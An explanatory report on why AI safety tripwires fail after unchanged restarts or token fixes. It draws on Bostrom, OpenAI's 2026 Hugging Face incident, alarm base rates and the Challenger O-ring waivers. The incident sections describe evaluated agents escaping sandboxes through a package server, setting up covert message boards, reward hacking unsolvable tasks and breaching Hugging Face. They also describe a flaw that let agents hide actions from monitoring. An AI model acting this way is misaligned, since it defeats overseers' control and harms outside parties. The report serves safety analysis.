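# Why safety tripwires fail when projects restart the system or fix only the failed test

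## What a safety tripwire is and why the response decides its value

A safety tripwire is a test or monitor set up in advance to stop or pause an AI system when signs of danger appear. Each triggering is called a trip. Projects use tripwires because developers cannot foresee everything a system will do. A trip gives them a warning and time to work out what went wrong while the system is stopped. How much protection the tripwire provides depends on how they use that time. If they restart the system with the same fault, the project is back where it was before the trip.

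### Bostrom's definition and warning

In *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014, pp. 137–138), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a tripwire as a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on a system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts it down if the tests show signs of dangerous activity. Programmers can then study recordings of the activity and change the system's code or its surroundings before restarting it. If the problem is deep, they can abandon the project.

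He sorted tripwires by what they watch:

- Behaviour: detectors around a confined AI pick up attempts to get out. One example is a fake network port that appears to lead to the internet and in fact leads to a shutdown switch.
- Ability: automated tests measure the AI's skills at frequent intervals. If it improves unexpectedly fast, or comes close to a dangerous level of competence, the project slows it down or pauses it.
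- Content: monitors inspect the AI's internal processes. A change in how the AI represents its final goals, for example, could trigger a shutdown and a review. Bostrom conceded that this may not be feasible for every design, since some neural networks are opaque.

Accounts shorter than Bostrom's tend to end at the shutdown. *Tripwire*, an entry on the forum LessWrong edited by the pseudonymous plex and Dakara, describes a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and switches the AI off automatically. In a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, triggering the tripwire ends the whole project. Bostrom's own account continues to the restart, where he expected trouble. Impatient programmers or managers may simply switch the system back on, or they may first make some token modification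 that keeps the tripwire from triggering on the next run. In either case, he wrote, "no safety has been gained even if the tripwire itself works exactly as intended".

This report covers two failures, the unchanged restart and the token fix. In an unchanged restart, the project runs the system again after a trip without removing what caused it. A token fix stops the tripwire from triggering again but leaves the underlying fault in place.

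The warning is more about people than machines. Bostrom's chapter separates two problems of delegation. Sponsors must get the engineers they hire to act in the sponsors' interest, and engineers must get the AI to act in theirs. The IEET summary calls the trouble between sponsors and engineers "nothing too unusual" and focuses on the AI. A tripwire is a tool for controlling the AI, but one that works perfectly can still protect nobody, because the response to it depends on the first problem, in which staff are under pressure to deliver.

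Bostrom recommended tripwires mainly for the development phase. He doubted that they could hold a full superintelligence, which might find a way around any tripwire people devise. In discussing confinement, he also noted that an AI that expects observers could malfunction in whatever way makes its reactivation most likely. Such an AI would be trying to influence the decision to restart it.

Katja Grace raised a broader objection in *Superintelligence 13*, her 2014 notes for an online reading group on the book. She argued that tripwires seem only to stall a dangerous AI. They don't let anyone use it safely at full capacity, and a less careful developer may overtake the one who stopped. Grace still thought such methods help in the short term, while people look for better solutions. If she is right, a tripwire mainly provides delay, and a project that cuts the delay short loses most of the benefit.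 Her notes also quote the writer Kevin Kelly, who was less worried because he expected people to change an AI's algorithms if they regretted its decisions. He may be right, but his view assumes that developers will find the right thing to change and take the time to change it, which the developers in Bostrom's scenario don't do.

### Tripwires in use today

Some tripwires are runtime monitors, programs that watch an AI system while it works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one the company built for a model that can work alone for very long periods. The monitor reviews the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. The user, who is also waiting for the result, is therefore the restart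 authority, the person or body whose approval a restart requires.

Other tripwires are evaluations that gate a release: a model must pass a set of tests before staff or customers may use it.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Developers publish these thresholds, and what they will do when a model reaches one, in frontier safety frameworks. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" to mean the capability itself. He describes a commitment that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. One of his candidates for X is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon.

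A threshold of this kind has no effect until somebody tests for it, and the test is a tripwire in Bostrom's sense. Karnofsky points out that most such tests were far easier than the dangerous task. It is reassuring when a model fails an easy test, but a pass leaves room to argue about whether the tripwire has been triggered. He therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that a developer could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well on such a test, the developer has no practical way left to show that the capability is absent, and should arguably act as though the model has it.

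Unlike with other trips, a model that crosses a capability threshold may be working exactly as designed, so the project needs to repair the protections around it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single government-controlled programme, recommends halting work at the threshold until effective mitigations are in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. This evidence, together with the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

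### The steps after a trip

A sound response runs in a fixed order:

1. Stop. The project halts the system and keeps the logs.
2. Find the cause. Investigators work out why the tripwire triggered and whether a real danger lay behind it.
3. Repair. Engineers remove the cause, or add a safeguard that contains it.
4. Retest. The project repeats the test that tripped and adds at least one held-out test, meaning a test that played no part in designing or training the repair.
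5. Decide on restart. The restart authority compares the results with the restart criteria, the written conditions that a stopped system must meet before it may run again. If it lets the system run although a safety requirement is not met, it records that decision as a waiver.

An unchanged restart skips every step between stopping the system and restarting it. A token fix is harder to spot because the project makes a change and runs a test afterwards, but it hasn't found the cause of the problem.

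OpenAI gives an unusually full public account of such a sequence. During limited internal use of its long-running model, monitoring found unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. It found, among other things, that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained the new model to retain them. It also turned the observed failures into new evaluations, built the monitor described above and let users see more of what the model was doing. To retest the system, it replayed a small set of the internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention.

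OpenAI did the work in the right order, and part of the repair addresses a cause it had identified. The evidence that the danger is gone is weaker. OpenAI gave no counts for the replay, and OpenAI itself judged the missed actions to be low severity. It also acknowledged that the model does not always attempt the same thing again when a session is replayed.

### Detection multiplied by response

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the later steps. Let a hazard be a real dangerous fault in a system, and suppose that the project removes hazards only by responding to trips. Then

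share of hazards removed = P(trip given hazard) × P(response removes the hazard given a trip)

where P stands for probability. Take a project with an excellent detector, which trips on 90% of hazards, and a poor response, which removes the hazard after 10% of those trips. It removes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or 9% of hazards. A second project has a mediocre detector that trips on only 50% of hazards, but its response works 80% of the time. It removes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, or 40%, more than four times as many. The percentages are invented for illustration; the structure holds for any values.

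The share of hazards removed is the detection rate multiplied by the response rate, so it can never exceed the smaller of the two. The project with the excellent detector removes 9% of hazards. A perfect detector would raise that to 10%, while keeping the same detector and raising the response rate from 10% to 20% would raise it to 18%. Spending money on better tests therefore removes very few additional hazards in an organisation that does not act on the results.

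The two factors also affect each other. A more sensitive detector usually produces more false alarms, and staff who have sat through many of them take the next alarm less seriously. Suppose a project raises detection from 60% to 90%, but the extra interruptions cut its effective response from 50% to 20%. The share of hazards removed falls from 30% to 18%, even though the tripwire detects more of them. A burglar who can persuade the guards that an alarm is unreliable doesn't need to disable it. The IEET summary describes a similar worry of Bostrom's, that developers may grow impatient if tripwires repeatedly hamper their progress.

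Commercial pressure also affects the response. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, warns that restricting a model can harm the company that does it, and that rival developers face a coordination problem. Developers may therefore prepare too little for restricting access, or set too high a bar for doing it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues that a single government project would have an advantage because no competitor could gain by keeping weaker safeguards. That would remove one source of haste, though the project's managers could still feel pressure to meet a deadline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, writing as chief executive of the developer Anthropic, says that loss of control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when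 something looks wrong. Either willingness or a requirement would raise the response factor.

The formula covers a single trip. Over several runs, a token fix appears to be worse than an unchanged restart, even though it looks more diligent. After an unchanged restart, the hazard is still there, but so is the tripwire, which at 90% detection will probably trip again and give the project another chance to respond. A token fix lowers the probability of detecting this hazard on every later run, possibly to zero. It also puts a passed test on file that a later reader may take for evidence of safety.

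### Telling a sound restart from a bad one

Restarting after a trip is often the right decision. If an investigation shows that the alarm was false, the system needs no repair, and keeping it off loses its use and gains nothing. If engineers have removed a real fault and a retest confirms the fix, the stop has served its purpose. But each of these justified restarts has a bad counterpart that looks much the same from outside.

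| Kind of restart | Danger behind the trip | What the project changed | What an observer sees that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a false alarm | None | Nothing, or the tripwire's settings | The system runs again |
| Unchanged restart | Real | Nothing that matters | The system runs again |
| After a real repair | Real | The cause | A change and a passed test |
| Token fix | Real | Whatever set off the alarm | A change and a passed test |

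Adjustments to the tripwire itself are especially hard to interpret. After restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI kept tuning the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, and it says this didn't weaken them. Good tuning would lead to fewer interruptions, but so would a monitor that had become too lax.

Outsiders may have little information about a restart, as happened with OpenAI in October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, states that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then tightened security, barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI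 published its own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, so for three weeks the public lacked even the developer's description of the repair.

The same Straits Times report covers a separate set of repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. Even if the patches are sound, nobody outside the company could tell from that exchange which row of the table they belong in.

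Engineers can make a token fix in good faith. They may believe they have found the cause, see the alarm stay silent and move on. A restart therefore needs a record of what tripped, what the investigators took to be the cause and on what evidence, what changed, which tests were held out, and who gave approval. It also needs restart criteria written before the trip, because criteria written afterwards are easily fitted to whatever repair is at hand. Bostrom advised designers to write down how they expect a system to behave and to set tripwires for any departure from it. Restart criteria similarly allow the project's own conduct to be checked against a standard written in advance.

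## How earlier warnings were handled before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks. The first two times, they let the work continue. The third time, they stopped it, made repairs and restarted, and within about a day the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 dates each decision, so outsiders can compare what staff knew with what they did.

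OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that it intended to keep off the internet and separate from one another. Many tasks needed extra software, so the agents could reach one shared service, JFrog's package store, Artifactory. Some agents were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber safeguards for this evaluation to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

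The table below sorts the decisions by kind. In an unchanged continuation, staff notice the danger and leave the system running as it was, whereas in an unchanged restart they stop it first. A narrow fix repairs only the part of the fault that has already appeared.

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board; forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI reports | Unchanged continuation |
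| 27 June | Network scanning by ExploitGym agents, who were also using a message board | Advised that the run need not stop | Unchanged continuation |
| 5–7 July | An administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | Closed the known routes, rebuilt the service, restarted | Narrow fix |
| 19–25 July | Unusual use of Artifactory credentials, then a link to Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation, then the model | Shutdown in stages |

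### Late May and June: the work continues

The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not complete as intended. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not open without the internet. It tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory served as a message board. The agents didn't need a security flaw for this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board.

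Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report that any action followed.

Leaving the agents alone risked both an escape and the research model learning unsafe behaviour, because the model trained during this period. Its training included reinforcement learning (RL), in which rewards shape a model's behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that agents had probed the computers around them increasingly often as the run went on, and that some had earned rewards by doing so. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also rose sharply. A stop in late May might have limited how much of this behaviour the model learned, but by July, repairing Artifactory could not undo what it had learned.

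On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents OpenAI meant to isolate were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Responders may have mistaken a serious alert for a routine one, because a cyber evaluation involves attacking software and so produces a lot of activity that looks like an attack. That might explain the scanning but not the message board, which had no place in the evaluation. The agents kept their administrator rights and then installed scripts that let them run commands on the Artifactory server. Eight days passed between the alert and the discovery of the compromise.

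### Early July: repair and restart

The agents were interrupted late on 4 July, when their heavy use of Artifactory took it down. A monitoring alert brought in incident responders on 5 July, and they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator-level control. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, then took the compromised system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version online less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

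On 5 and 6 July, staff removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The repairs kept agents off the internet only briefly. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Thirty-five hours later, just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet. OpenAI says they used a separate, previously unknown flaw. By that afternoon they had also started a new message board in a different form.

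The rebuild had erased the old board. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the technical report, calls the erasure a side effect. The leaders handling the incident did not know the board existed.

Even deliberately removing a channel might have achieved little, because the agents were using several improvised ones at once, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with Redwood Research. A smaller board was active about five hours before the one that became their main board. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create such boards since at least May. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

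The agents got in by combining flaws in Hugging Face's systems with login credentials already exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

### Late July: a shutdown in stages

Hugging Face announced the security incident on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected its own data.

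An OpenAI monitoring tool detected unusual use of Artifactory credentials at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The damage to OpenAI's own systems grew considerably in the five and a half hours between, while people were still investigating the alert. Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of a machine that Artifactory ran on and created an administrator account.

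On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both. OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and disclosed its involvement the next day. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, the files that store what a model has learned. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Staff found one more version in the family on 29 July and shut it down too. Finding and stopping every copy took ten days from the alarm, even though OpenAI had mobilised teams across the company.

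### Whether the July repair was a token fix

On 5 and 6 July, staff closed a serious flaw, told the vendor about it and revoked a login that the agents had been sharing. They also left the alarms on, which they would have had no reason to do if they had only wanted to stop the alerts. If the fault was a hole in Artifactory, they found and repaired it.

The agents' behaviour was an example of a wider fault, reward hacking, which means earning a reward or test score by a route the designers did not intend. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. METR cites an estimate from the ExploitGym team that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so an agent given one of them can succeed only by cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898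 tasks, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR found that they then spent days looking for ways to fool the expected check, and that this work led to the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report places more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, though its blog post also describes the attempts to satisfy the scorer. The scorer in OpenAI's version of the evaluation didn't check the method, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day.

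Agents this persistent will look for another way out when they find one closed. After the restart on 7 July, they had the same training, the same kind of impossible task and a great deal of computing time to keep trying. The July repair was a token fix because it left the underlying fault in place. It also quieted the alarms, as token fixes usually do. The agents were online from 8 July, but OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July.

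"Narrow fix" is still the fairer description of what the responders did, since they repaired all of the fault they could see. In both cases, anyone approving a restart should ask what the system is likely to try next if the repair works. Asking that on 7 July would have drawn attention to the unsolvable tasks and to the lack of any monitor on the agents' reasoning. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations.

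### Impatience or broken escalation

Bostrom expected impatient programmers or managers to cause bad restarts. The published record contains little direct evidence of impatience here. The rebuild took under six hours and the restart came two days later, but that speed could reflect efficiency rather than impatience. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart, what conditions they applied or what deadlines they faced, so impatience remains possible.

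There is much better evidence that escalation failed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. But one team at the company had seen the board in late May, and the on-call responders had found it on 27 June. OpenAI accepts in its blog post that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and escalated them contributed to the incident.

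Poor escalation doesn't explain everything, though. The on-call staff on 27 June had the facts and judged that the run could continue. They treated the message board as a detail of the evaluation, when it showed that the isolation had failed. The leaders who restarted the evaluations in July knew of an administrator-level compromise, and the decision to revoke the agents' credentials suggests that they knew where it came from. OpenAI describes no attempt at that stage to find out why agents had attacked the service.

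Impatience and poor escalation can also reinforce each other. A manager who has not heard about the message board sees a broken server, a patch and a queue of delayed evaluations. Restarting looks safe and waiting would delay the evaluations further, so even mild pressure is enough to make the manager restart. Better reporting would have made that decision harder.

OpenAI's technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post, published the same day, says "should have". Only the second wording amounts to admitting that the lack of an earlier response was a mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Both descriptions are accurate, because the leaders missed the message board and the staff who had seen it failed to act.

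### Whether better monitoring would have helped

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It offers several pieces of evidence, and they vary in strength:

- Filters that screen customers' cyber requests would have flagged the ExploitGym outputs. But ExploitGym asks for hacking, so the filters would presumably have flagged a well-behaved run as well.
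- An automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested. This is better evidence, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.
- With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of the baseline. That makes the behaviour rarer, but it doesn't raise an alarm when the behaviour occurs.

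OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR quotes one expressing delight at finding a shared message board and other agents. Text like that would have been harder to dismiss than a report of network scanning. OpenAI could also have used such a monitor without spoiling its measurement of the models' full ability, because the monitor only reads the reasoning and doesn't restrict what a model can do.

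When OpenAI searched through past runs after the incident, it improved its monitoring techniques specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed monitor benefited from that work, its success on the same incident doesn't show how well it would detect a new one.

The other reason is that an alert a day or so before the break-in would have come on 9 or 10 July, after OpenAI had already detected the problem twice without removing it. The late-May team had seen the board more than six weeks before the break-in, and the on-call responders had seen it two weeks before. Another alert would have helped only if staff had treated it differently from the one on 27 June.

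### Changes to OpenAI's incident response

OpenAI's announced changes to its incident response address this weakness more directly. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and set a response for each level of severity. Under a rule like that, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had to report the message board, regardless of how important they thought it was.

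The protocol will apply to employees' concerns as well as automated alerts, so it would have covered the team in late May. It will name the groups that must take part in a response and specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration. For the most severe alerts from its monitors, OpenAI now expects responders to pause any activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes.

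In August 2026, much of this was still a plan. OpenAI wrote that it was "developing" the escalation triggers and that the protocol "will" settle decision rights. Naming someone to authorize restarts also doesn't settle what that person should require before approving one. After the break-in, OpenAI let each kind of work resume only with monitoring, review and limits on network access, and it did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations. Its account of the 7 July restart mentions no comparable requirements.

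### What outside investigators could check

Almost everything public about the decisions before 7 July comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did after the restart, but not enough to judge whether approving the restart was reasonable.

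METR also reports that its investigators could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack. They had too much text to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also played a small part in the attack. They found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, which affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

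METR has called for stronger arrangements than these. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. METR also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. It has counted 44 cases in which a large developer's agent escaped from its test environment, fabricated results or went against what its users wanted.

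All of that would depend on the company's consent unless a law required it, but a legal investigation does not need that consent. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office has sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident and other state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents may show who approved the restart on 7 July and what they had heard about the message board.

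## The first decision: stop the system or dismiss the alarm

The first decision after a tripwire goes off is whether to stop the system or treat the alarm as false, and somebody often has to make it quickly and with little information. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this decision on 27 June and let the ExploitGym run continue. Capable people often choose wrongly, usually for understandable reasons. Most of the alarms they have seen were false, and the scares they remember ended well.

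### Most alarms are false, and stopping still pays

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous. A tripwire detects 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly triggers on 2% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 runs, it produces these alarms:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 |
| Safe | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 4.5%. The tripwire is fairly accurate, but safe runs are so much more common than unsafe ones that even a small error rate produces 21 false alarms for every real one. An engineer who assumes that every alarm is false will be right more than 95% of the time. The first 20 alarms in an engineer's career also have a 39% chance (0.9546^20) of all being false, which would give the engineer good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

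Whether to stop also depends on the costs. Let a stop cost 1 unit, mostly in lost time, and let a missed danger cost 500. Dismissing an alarm then has an expected loss of 0.045 × 500, or about 23 units, against 1 for stopping. The project should stop, even though the alarm is almost certainly false. In general, stopping pays when

P(danger given an alarm) × cost of a missed danger > cost of a stop

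With this tripwire, stopping is worthwhile as long as a missed danger does more than about 22 times as much harm as a stop. The calculation assumes that stopping prevents the harm. If stopping worked only half the time, it would still avert an expected loss of about 11 units while causing a loss of 1. These figures are invented, and a project would have to estimate its own. But staff who ask only whether an alarm is probably false are ignoring how much harm could follow if they dismiss a real one.

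Hospitals have measured how people behave when most alarms are false. Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as harmful drug interactions, and doctors can usually override the warning. The review article *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, citing work by Phansalkar and colleagues, gives override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes a large academic medical centre where doctors and other staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of those alerts clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with narrower criteria, which cut alerts by 75%, and staff accepted it more readily.

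If 92% of alerts don't matter, a perfect doctor would override 92% of them, so a high override rate doesn't prove that staff are careless. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false positives can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent harm. To find out whether that has happened, a hospital has to examine the overridden alerts and count how many were real. An AI developer would have to do the same with the alarms its staff dismissed.

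Narrower alerts can get more attention. One system warned clinicians when they prescribed common anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes affect how they break down the drugs. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had already had such a painkiller. The figures imply that they overrode 37 of the 949 alerts for other patients, or 4%. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug before without trouble could take it again.

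### Near misses that look like successes

That reasoning is sound if the earlier outcome shows that the drug is safe for the patient, but not if the patient was just lucky. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. It argues that people count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards, so organisations learn less from them than from obvious failures.

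In the first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and the manager who failed differently from both. A manager who escapes disaster by luck therefore gets similar feedback to one who ran the project well.

The second set of studies tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data on past failures, but left out a final paragraph about near misses for the control group. Those who read that paragraph tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by saying that a near miss can make people feel safer without a matching change in the calculated statistical risk. Bad choices in these exercises caused no real damage, so the studies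 are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a real control room.

A safe outcome is often only weak evidence of safety. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a recurring fault is dangerous, and that a dangerous fault would cause a disaster on 10% of the runs where it appears. One safe run lowers their estimate only to 47%, because a run with a dangerous fault would still finish safely nine times in ten. After six safe runs the estimate is still 35%, though most people would by then feel far more confident that the fault is harmless.

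How people describe a near miss also affects what they do about it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied this using situations such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. People became complacent when they saw the near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and took more precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened. A report on a trip should therefore include what would have happened if one lucky circumstance had been different. A manager is more likely to act on "the agent tried to reach the internet and one filter stopped it" than on "the agent failed to reach the internet", even though both describe the same event.

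### Six waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings. The secondary ring was meant to hold if the primary one failed.

Seven months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had taken apart a booster's nozzle joint after an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, more than the 0.090-inch maximum in the engineers' model, and had also begun to erode the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint applied until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason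 to conclude it would not occur on the coming flight.

The constraint was a tripwire with written restart criteria, and Mulloy repeatedly waived it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) counts six consecutive waivers before Challenger, and the Marshall records that investigators read into evidence there list six flights: 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C. A seventh waiver, for Challenger itself, is less certain. Mulloy and a colleague testified that the constraint was still in force for that flight and had been waived. But staff had wrongly marked the problem as closed in the tracking system, so nobody flagged it at the readiness review and no project signature exists for a waiver.

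Mulloy's team had also come to apply the constraint less strictly than it was written. He told the Rogers Commission that it required them to "address" the problem at each review. When the chairman asked whether that meant "think about it", Mulloy said it meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". The written rule required grounds to believe that the problem would not recur, but in practice engineers only had to show that the damage resembled what they had seen before. Each damaged ring from a safe flight widened that experience, so the condition for flying became easier to meet.

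One reason for continuing to fly was a stronger leak check. Technicians now tested the nozzle joint at 200 pounds per square inch, which gave them more assurance that the primary ring could seal. But the pressure also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. According to the Rogers Commission, O-ring problems in the nozzle joint affected 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100, and 88% at 200. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA said they had known that more holes could mean more erosion.

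The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the fatal leak came from a field joint, which connects two sections of the booster. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that when the erosion analysis failed for one joint, he should have doubted the analysis for the other. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in a July 1985 memo that the same failure could happen in a field joint, where the secondary ring might not hold. Enforcing the constraint would have grounded the whole shuttle and given NASA time to consider that warning. Repairing only the nozzle joint would have lifted the constraint and left the fatal fault in place.

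### Whether NASA's managers broke the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster as a likely case of misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that the commission's report made it look as though "amoral, calculating managers" had ignored the danger. After reading the original records, she concluded that the managers had followed NASA's procedures, and she called what had happened the normalization of deviance. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024), the term means that engineers repeatedly found evidence that the booster was not performing as predicted and reinterpreted it as acceptable.

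Vaughan's *System Effects*, written after the loss of a second shuttle, explains why the warnings did not alarm the people who received them. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage came in unusual conditions that they did not expect to recur. Other damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign the booster was working normally. Following every procedure reassured them further. Senior reviewers could not easily correct the mistake because they relied on the project team for information, an arrangement Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

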